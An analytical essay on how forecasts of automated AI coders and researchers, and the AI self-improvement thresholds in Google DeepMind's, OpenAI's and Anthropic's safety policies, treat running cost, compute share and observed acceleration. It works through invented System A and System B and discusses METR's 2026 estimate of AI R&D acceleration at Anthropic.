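At a company with more chips per engineer, an AI can meet the 5% compute budget and still cost more than the engineers it matches. If the lab had ten times as many GPUs and the same staff, 5% of its compute would cost $4.38 billion a year. An AI that needed all of this to match the engineers would be an AC by the formal definition, but the lab would save more than $3 billion a year by keeping its engineers instead. At these prices, the compute and cost tests are equally strict at about 1,140 GPUs per engineer. OpenBrain has roughly 6,000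 per researcher, so the 5% budget would be the easier test there.

An employer might also refuse for reasons unrelated to cost. It might not trust the AI's code, or might want to keep people who understand its systems. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update expected that managers who know about code would soon be able to direct AI coders, but asked where a company without human coders would find such managers.

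The 5% budget avoids these complications by assuming how a company divides its compute. Another reader asked why the model fixes the shares instead of letting companies allocate compute optimally. One of the developers replied, in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that it was unclear what "optimal" should mean and that the team had expected other improvements to affect the results more. A definition based on an employer's preference lets the company decide how to divide its compute, but that preference is hard to observe because no company will likely have to choose between all of its engineers and all of its AI.

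### When the skill arrives before the budget

A reader's comment in the same discussion tests whether cost is part of the AC milestone. The reader argued that new capabilities were becoming much more expensive to run, even though the price of any given capability was falling by 90% a year. The reader could therefore imagine an AC arriving in 2031 that companies couldn't afford to use until 2035.

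The reply was that the AC "has efficiency definitions built in", so in the reader's scenario it would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be only a very expensive replication of its abilities. The person replying also doubted the scenario was likely, because most of the relevant recent gains had not come from using more compute to run models, and because expensive capabilities usually become cheap very quickly.

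If costs fall tenfold each year, the four-year wait implied by the reader's dates means that the 2031 system costs 10,000 times too much. By comparison, System B is 100 times as expensive to run as System A but exceeds the AC budget by a factor of only nine.

### How much of the forecast change came from the definition

The forecasters changed the milestone and rebuilt their model at the same time, so the difference between the old and new headline dates reflects both changes. To separate them, the AI Futures Project ran both models on the old milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), using Lifland's parameter estimates. With every parameter at its median, the 2025 time-horizon model gives January 2027 and the new model gives December 2031. The change of milestone explains none of this five-year difference, since both runs use the same one.

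| Change to the model | Approximate delay to the SC |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to progress | 1 year |

The largest correction is that the new model accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, the efficiency of AI software would grow twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated the contribution of the AIs that come before the SC. A bug caused about half of that overestimate, and the rest came from an optimistic assumption about how the benefits build up.

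The five-year difference assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. With a steady exponential trend instead, the old model forecasts the superhuman coder (SC) for September 2028, and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

Changing the definition moved the headline date in the opposite direction. Lifland's median for the AC in the new model was late 2030, about a year before the SC date. That gap is a rough estimate, because the AC date is the median of many simulations and the SC date comes from a single run. But it is within the 9 to 22 months allowed in the corrected 2025 forecast for reaching the SC's speed and numbers, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the SC as only "somewhat stronger" than the AC.

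The easier definition therefore offset about one of the five years. It also makes the change in Lifland's personal forecast look smaller than it was. The median was 2030 for the SC in early 2025 and mid-2032 for the AC in December, so the date became about two years later even though the milestone was easier. These forecasts include adjustments for things the models leave out.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

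The AC forecasts moved earlier in both 2026 updates. The table gives each forecaster's median, including personal adjustments to the model's results.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, the main reason was faster progress in agentic coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and newly tested models continued the faster trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

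Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to be an AC, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate. He made the change because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The definition of the AC stayed the same, but if time horizons double every four months, this revision alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

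By August, Lifland and colleagues had become unsure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an AC, so they added two other ways of estimating when an AC would arrive.

Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

Waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

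Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the AC, which would add three or four months. Kokotajlo used the lower figure because the model leaves out coding tasks that AI can do but less efficiently than people.

Today's uplift is a bigger source of uncertainty. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4. The wait is 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

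A reader of the August update doubted that a speed-up for human coders could show when a company would be willing to fire them. In the 20-part project, if the AI could never do the last part, the engineers would still finish 20 times as fast with its help, but the AI alone would never finish. The forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work until it can do all of it, so uplift shows how close it is to that point. The extrapolation therefore works only if no last part of the work remains beyond AI's abilities for long.

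The other new method is to extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and guess how much it would earn when it first had an AC. Revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points that models gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Readers also pointed out that a company could sell more AI services without getting much closer to an AI that works without human coders.

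Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to uplift and found it encouraging that all three methods predicted similar dates. None of the methods directly measures whether an AI could replace the coders using 5% of the company's compute. For example, engineers could report a high uplift from AI that used far more compute than that.

### The November 2026 forecast

By November the forecasters were focusing on the SAR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic.

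The update's opening describes the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This description doesn't include a compute budget. It also sets a higher human standard than the December 2025 definition, which compares the AI with the best researcher at one company.

Leaving out the budget could make a large difference for the SAR. In the invented lab, 1% of the compute costs about $88 million a year, less than the cost of 90 engineers. A company choosing between AI researchers and the best human team in the world would probably be willing to spend far more. It could easily prefer an AI that used 10% of the lab's compute to choose experiments, but that AI would use ten times the December budget.

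The forecasters combined several methods that treat compute differently. One takes the AI Futures Model and keeps only the simulations that match the acceleration implied by METR's estimate. This gives a median of February 2027 for the SAR, or somewhat later when the simulations must also match an estimate for May 2026. Since the model is unchanged, the 1% and 5% budgets presumably still apply. Another method extrapolates staff reports of how much AI helps them, which gives mid-2028. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which gives late 2027. These last two trends would look the same whether the AI used 5% or 20% of a company's compute.

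In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz describes the SAR as an AI that can take over AI research, without mentioning what it costs to run. An expensive system could meet that description but not the December definition, so someone using the description would have reason to expect the milestone earlier.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the step from the SAR to the TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence, which concerns the automation of AI research, has no bearing on whether such automation would quickly produce an AI that outperforms experts in other fields. People who expect slower progress often think that AI companies would first have to collect data from those fields. The definition of a TED-AI allows only three months for this, so a SAR that needed two years to learn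 other professions would not yet be a TED-AI, however cheap it was to run.

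## Definitions that require AI work to cost no more than human work

Some definitions compare an AI's cost with the cost of the people it would replace. The main example is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which lists capabilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions, including the ability to automate AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The threshold has no condition on speed, number of copies or compute share.

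If only running costs count, the invented laboratory's System A passes easily, while System B fails until its cost falls fourfold.

### How the wording changed

| Version | What the AI must automate | Cost condition | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The AI research and development pipeline | "a fraction of human labor costs" | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The same pipeline | "a competitive cost", compared with people using AI tools | Level 4 |
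| 3.0 (September 2025) | The work of any Google team improving AI capabilities | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | Level 4 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | Level 4 |

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set the cost condition at a fraction of human labour costs, so the current condition is easier to meet. Version 1.0 also suggested that such an AI might enable "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities, meaning growth that accelerates so sharply that, mathematically, it becomes infinite by a particular date. Very cheap AI labour makes rapid growth more plausible because a company could buy many times as much research for the same money, whereas at cost parity it could buy only as much as before.

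Google DeepMind didn't specify what fraction of the human cost it meant. If it meant a tenth, requiring AI work to cost no more than human work would let AI meet the condition a year or two earlier, at the rates of cost decline used in earlier sections.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind specified a comparison with "humans augmented by AI tools", which makes the test harder as the tools improve. Suppose AI tools double an engineer's output and cost $75 an hour, roughly what the median OpenAI researcher was spending on agents in August 2026. In the invented lab, an engineer with these tools costs $575 an hour and does two hours' worth of work in that time, so each hour's worth costs about $290. System B then costs seven times as much as its human competitor instead of four. In the 20-part coding project from the previous section, engineers with AI finish about 20 times as fast as engineers alone,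 so an AI working alone could cost no more than about a twentieth as much as unaided engineers to pass the test.

Google DeepMind dropped the reference to AI tools in version 3.0. The new wording is vaguer on this point, although the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the new definitions as sharper. The comparison can reasonably be read as still including AI tools, since a Google team's costs and output would already reflect any it uses.

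If "any team" means every team, the change from a pipeline to "any team" also makes the test harder. Suppose an AI can do half of a company's research at a tenth of the human cost, and the other half at 1.7 times the human cost. Its average cost is 90% of the human cost, so it is competitive for the pipeline as a whole, but it still costs more than human work for the teams in the second half. If automating a single team were enough, the threshold would be much easier to reach.

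### What "all-inclusive" could include

The glossary in version 3.1 doesn't define "all-inclusive costs". The narrowest reading counts only the computing power used to run the AI. A broader one could add failed attempts, the experiments the AI runs, the time people spend checking its work, and the cost of connecting it to the company's code and tools.

The table below shows how much this matters for the invented lab. Suppose that half of each system's attempts fail, which doubles the running cost, and that an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of work. The lab also spends $100 million on integration, spread over the 2 million hours its engineers work in a year. Experiments use half of the lab's compute, or $2,190 per engineer-hour. Each row adds one cost to those above it.

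| Costs included | Engineer | System A | Cost ratio of A | System B | Cost ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour or running costs | $500 | $20 | 0.04 | $2,000 | 4 |
| Failed attempts | $500 | $40 | 0.08 | $4,000 | 8 |
| Human review | $500 | $165 | 0.33 | $4,125 | 8.3 |
| Integration | $500 | $215 | 0.43 | $4,175 | 8.4 |
| Experiments | $2,690 | $2,405 | 0.89 | $6,365 | 2.4 |

A costs less than an engineer throughout, but the saving shrinks from 96% to about 11%. B's cost ratio roughly doubles when the lab counts failed attempts, then falls sharply when it counts experiments. Experiments add the same cost to both sides, so they move every ratio closer to one. If the lab had ten times as many GPUs per engineer and still used half of them for experiments, B's final ratio would be about 1.2. A company could reasonably call that "approximately comparable", even though B's labour costs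 more than eight times as much as an engineer's.

Experiments cost the same for the AI and for people only if the AI uses them as well as people do. With the other costs included, A becomes more expensive than the engineers once it uses about 13% more experiment compute than they do. An AI that writes code almost for free could therefore fail the test by choosing experiments badly.

An AI whose work needs human review may not have "fully" automated the job. But if the company checks the work only as a safety precaution, it could reasonably count the checking as part of the AI's cost instead. With running costs and failed attempts included, A would cost more than an engineer only if an engineer spent more than about 55 minutes checking each hour's worth of A's work.

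The hourly cost of the AI depends on how many engineers' work the lab spreads one-off costs over. The $100 million for integration adds $50 an hour if the AI replaces 1,000 engineers, but $5,000 an hour if the lab charges it all to one team of ten. If A cost $1 billion to train and the lab charged all of that to the first year of replacing its 1,000 engineers, training would add $500 an hour, as much as an engineer costs. A lab that had already trained the model to sell to customers would probably leave the training cost out.

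### Automating any team without automating them all

Suppose B's running cost, the only cost the lab counts, has fallen to $500 an hour. Each human-speed copy now needs 250 GPUs. Replacing a team of ten takes 2,500 GPUs, or 0.5% of the lab's total. Replacing all 1,000 engineers with copies running at the same time would take half of the lab's GPUs. B could therefore automate any one team at cost parity without being able to automate all of them and leave enough compute for their experiments.

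The lab could use the money it saved on salaries to rent more GPUs, if any were available. But the threshold can be met even if none are, whereas the automated coder has to replace the whole coding staff using 5% of a company's compute.

Without a speed condition, the definition leaves more to the company's judgement. An AI might produce the same results as a team for the same money but take a year over work that the team finishes in a month. Few managers would say that it had fully automated the team's work. An AI that did a month's work in an hour would count the same as one that took a month.

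### How Google DeepMind tests for the threshold

In practice, Google DeepMind has tested skill under a time limit. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out two that need internet access. The model had 32 hours for each task, divided into 16 two-hour attempts. Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts in all and repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, taking the best score in each sample. It used the average for one task because the model had no access to its score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

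A time limit doesn't limit cost. If Systems A and B each ran one human-speed copy for 32 hours, A would cost $640 and B $64,000, while an engineer would cost $16,000. Both systems could get the same score, although only A is cheaper than the engineer. The human cost parity rule in the AI 2027 forecasts would distinguish between them because it limits spending.

The omission made no difference to the result for Gemini 3 Pro, because its total score was well below the level at which Google DeepMind would worry that a model was close to the threshold. The company considers RE-Bench a useful early warning because its tasks are only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Once a model does well, the company will need other evidence. The framework already allows the company to use information about how much AI is speeding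 up its own research, and the company's financial accounts could show what that help costs.

By October 2026, AI was doing more of the work in AI research and development. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components, but that people were still involved. This suggests that the threshold's "fully automate" condition was still unmet, regardless of the AI's cost.

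### What the threshold triggers

Google DeepMind recommends level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND for a model that reaches the threshold. Precautions at this level may include isolating the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and strengthening security at data centres. The company stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt this standard. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing such a model or using it internally for high-risk work.

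Version 3.0 required this for "large scale" internal use. Version 3.1 instead requires it for "high-risk" use and gives automating AI research as an example. The change matters for expensive systems because a company might run only a few copies and still use them for important research.

The cost condition fits poorly with the reason for the security. Google DeepMind worries that someone with unrestricted access to the model and enough computing power could quickly develop much more powerful AI, and it notes that most of the dangers it considers in this area involve well-resourced actors. A government that stole System B might be willing to pay four times an American engineer's wage to run it, especially if it couldn't hire enough engineers. But B wouldn't yet have reached the threshold, so the framework wouldn't recommend level 4 on this ground.

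There are reasons to accept this gap. Strict security slows research, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that level 4 may have "substantial innovation costs". A thief would also need 1,000 GPUs for each human-speed copy of B. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, which could give it time to prepare while B is still too expensive. It also recommends level 3 for a separate threshold, which covers AI that has already substantially accelerated AI progress and has no cost condition.

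### "Better and more cheaply": the AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts sets a stricter condition in its surveys of AI researchers, defining high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines must beat human workers on both quality and cost, without help from human reviewers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so machines can qualify before any employer uses them.

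The cost condition is also much harder to meet for "every task" than for engineering alone, because machines would have to cost less than low-paid workers as well as AI researchers. At $20 an hour, System A is far cheaper than the lab's engineers but more expensive than a worker who earns $10 an hour.

AI Impacts asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from the survey, which covered 2,778 researchers in late 2023.

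| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates are now old, but the gap between them is still informative. The respondents put the second milestone 69 years after the first, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The cost condition can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both questions.

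Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. Respondents considered several particular occupations before estimating when machines could do all occupations, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Neither difference obviously explains the 69-year gap. By comparison, making a cost condition ten times stricter delays a milestone by only one or two years if costs fall at the rates used above. Survey answers can therefore depend much more on how a question describes the work than on how cheap the work must be.

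### Davidson's "readily"

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, that AI can "readily" perform. The word "readily" includes a cost condition. It means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and reorganise their work so that AI could do the task, and that they could make these changes within a year. Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time between AI that can readily perform 20% of these tasks and AI that can readily perform all of them.

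This definition is clearer than Google DeepMind's about integration because it requires that adapting the workplace be worth the cost. If the hypothetical lab counts the cost of failed attempts and human review, System A saves it $335 for each hour of an engineer's work, or $670 million a year. The lab would recover the $100 million it spent on integration in about two months. But if the changes took two years, A could not yet "readily" do the work, however much it saved. Neither Google DeepMind's threshold nor the AI Impacts definition has a time limit like this.

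Profitability also differs from cost parity, because an AI that costs more than a worker can still be profitable if the company needs more work than it can get from people.

### Wages as a yardstick

If a company needs a fixed amount of some kind of work, cost parity is a good guide to when it will replace people with AI. A company with 1,000 invoices to process gains nothing by processing them twice, so it will switch to AI when AI is cheaper. Research is different because a company can usually benefit from more of it, and the number of people who can do it well is limited.

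Suppose the invented lab wants 100 more engineers, and can attract them only by offering enough to raise the cost of an engineer from $500 to $600 an hour. It has to give its existing 1,000 engineers the same rise. Its hourly bill goes up from $500,000 to $660,000, so each additional engineer really costs:

$160,000 ÷ 100 = $1,600 an hour

If the extra work is worth that much, the lab should be willing to pay almost $1,600 an hour for an AI that can do it, more than three times the $500 it pays its engineers. If running costs fell tenfold a year, System B's would reach $1,600 in about five weeks but would take seven months to reach $500. For most of those seven months, the lab would be buying research labour from an AI that failed the parity test.

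The OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile in Fortune's report were already spending more than $7,000 a day on agents. Over an eight-hour day, that is more than $875 an hour, well above the hourly cost of an engineer in the invented lab. Those agents may do far more work than one person could, so the figure doesn't show that AI costs more than people for the same work.

Wages also vary between researchers. B costs four times as much as an ordinary engineer at the lab, but only 40% as much as a star researcher who costs $10 million a year. If B could do both jobs equally well, it would pass the test against a team of stars but not against a team of ordinary engineers. AI may also lower wages by reducing the number of researchers companies need, and an AI would then have to become cheaper to stay at parity.

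Wages are easier to use as a benchmark than the value of extra research, because a company knows what it pays but largely has to guess what the research is worth. Another approach is to look at how companies divide their spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of spending on AI research and development, among other measures. A shift from salaries to computing could show that a company was buying AI labour, even if that labour cost several times the human wage.

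In the invented lab, however, this measure would barely change, because compute already makes up about 90% of the lab's combined spending on compute and engineers. If the lab kept all its engineers and spent another $1 billion a year on running B, compute's share would rise by only about one percentage point. Spending the same amount on GPUs for experiments would raise the share equally.

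## Thresholds that measure acceleration and leave cost out

Some thresholds in AI companies' safety policies mention neither wages nor computing power. They describe what an AI can do, or how much it has sped up AI progress. An AI that costs $2,000 an hour can meet a threshold for skill, but a company that can afford only a few copies usually won't make much faster progress.

### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher

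OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds for several dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the general rules. A model that reaches a High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold needs them during development.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, defines High self-improvement as a model having an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

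A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. Or it can produce a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI calls this second condition a lagging indicator because the model must sustain that pace for several months.

None of these definitions sets a price or a compute share. The High threshold comes closest to setting a number of copies, because it describes one assistant per researcher. With 5% of its compute, the invented laboratory can run only one copy of System B for every 40 engineers, so B would probably not meet the High threshold.

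The leading indicator has no such implicit cost limit. If B were a superhuman research scientist, it would meet the Critical threshold whether it cost $2,000 or $2 million an hour.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind: faster progress

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. An AI system could meet that threshold regardless of price. A higher threshold required AI to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

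In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises the version of the threshold that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra, it has two parts. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Her summary includes no price, number of copies or compute share.

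Google DeepMind has an acceleration threshold as well as the cost-parity threshold in the previous section. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. The company gives no figure for "substantially". It recommends a lower level of security for this threshold than for full automation, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would get less of the benefit.

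The table applies each test to a version of System B that has the necessary skill but is still too expensive to use widely.

| Threshold | What it measures | Would B meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to every researcher | Probably not |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Skill | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Progress five times as fast as in 2024 | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 (entry-level researcher) | Skill | Yes |
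| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast, observed or expected | Only if Anthropic expects B to become affordable |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially faster progress that has already happened | No |

### How much AI labour it takes to double progress

An acceleration threshold can demand a great deal of affordable labour without mentioning cost. Cotra works out roughly how much.

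AI capabilities depend on training compute and on the quality of algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are about equally important, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the acceleration:

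2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times the labour

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. These are serial uplifts, so hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Suppose Systems A and B can do all of the invented lab's research, and the lab keeps its 1,000 engineers. The next table counts hours worked over a year and uses the square-root rule to convert the larger workforce into speed.

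| System | Share of the lab's compute | Engineers and AI workers, in engineers' hours | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5% | 1,110 | 1.05 |
| B | 100% | 3,190 | 1.8 |
| A | 5% | 11,950 | 3.5 |
| A | 7% | 16,330 | 4.0 |
| A | 37% | 82,030 | 9.1 |

Even with every GPU in the lab, B can't deliver a fourfold speed-up, and the lab would have none left for experiments. A falls slightly short on the 5% budget that the automated coder (AC) allows. To reach the upper end of Cotra's range, A would need more than a third of the lab's compute, and the loss of experiments would cancel some of the gain. An acceleration threshold can therefore be harder for a compute-intensive system to meet than an explicit compute budget.

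The exception is an AI that is valuable in small numbers. The researchers interviewed by Kokotajlo and Lifland expected choosing better experiments to help more than better coding. If a few copies of B could choose experiments for the whole lab, they might speed up its research considerably at $2,000 an hour each. B is much less useful as a coder because the lab needs a large amount of coding.

### Arguments for and against ignoring cost

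The main argument for ignoring cost is that it gives a company more time to improve its security. A threshold based on skill alone would apply on the day B was ready. If costs fall tenfold a year, that is seven months to a year before B would reach cost parity or fit the AC's budget.

A cost condition also means an unchanged model can cross the threshold because the company has bought better chips or found a cheaper way to run it. Safety testing may miss this. Google DeepMind requires a new assessment of a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. A version of B with the same skill at a quarter of the price might not trigger a new assessment, even though it would now meet the company's cost-parity condition. The company can choose to test more often.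 But under a threshold that ignored cost, B would already have passed, so the price cut would make no difference.

However, a threshold that leaves cost out can lead to burdensome precautions for very little benefit. In the invented lab, B speeds up labour by about 5% on the AC's budget, and strict security could easily slow the engineers by more than that. If such alarms happened often, staff and governments might also take later ones less seriously.

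Skill is also hard to define without some limit on spending. A weak model that makes a million attempts at a task and keeps the best one may match a strong model that makes a single attempt. Testers have to stop somewhere, so every test has a cost limit even if the definition has none. Stating the limit would at least let outsiders judge whether it was sensible.

A skill threshold is not always reached before an acceleration threshold. AI may help researchers a great deal before it can replace any of them. If so, a threshold that requires full automation will be reached too late, even if it ignores cost. METR (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's case in its February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had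 framed the questions.

Acceleration thresholds avoid that problem but can be met too late for another reason. Google DeepMind's threshold is met only after the acceleration has happened, so the company would already be using the model before the stronger security applied.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence on an acceleration threshold comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

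Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

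The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of models matters because 1.9 is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2 and 1.4 is well below it.

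Benchmarks also measure progress more narrowly than the threshold requires. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to more complex work. METR compares the recent rate of progress with the rate over a period of about 19 months, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. The true acceleration is larger than METR's comparison shows if AI was already helping in 2025, because METR's baseline is then too high, and smaller if progress was unusually fast at some earlier time.

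Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table describing important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

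### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. That would fall short if the threshold requires AI to double progress by itself, but an overall figure of 2 would be enough if progress only has to double with AI as the main reason. Cotra's summary supports the second, less demanding reading, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

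Compute for experiments complicates the attribution. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that to METR's 80% would put AI's share at about 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half after accounting for the extra compute.

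METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve this, since a company can expand its experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic did expand its experiments in proportion, based on a claim about incentives rather than a measurement. And if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still indirectly responsible for the result. Either view is compatible with a threshold based on whether acceleration is "plausibly" due to AI.

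### Observed and expected progress

Anthropic's statements in 2026 show how much a small difference can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of research. In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

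METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It said this judgment was based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

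Allowing a company to count expected progress removes some of the delay in an acceleration threshold. If the invented lab had just built B, it would observe almost no acceleration, but it could reasonably expect some within a few years as B became cheaper. Whether B passed would depend on how far ahead the lab looked and how fast it thought costs would fall. Two companies with the same AI could reach different answers, and outsiders would find a forecast harder to check than a benchmark score.

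METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This gives Anthropic's expectation some independent support.

### What Claude does, and what it uses

Anthropic also estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

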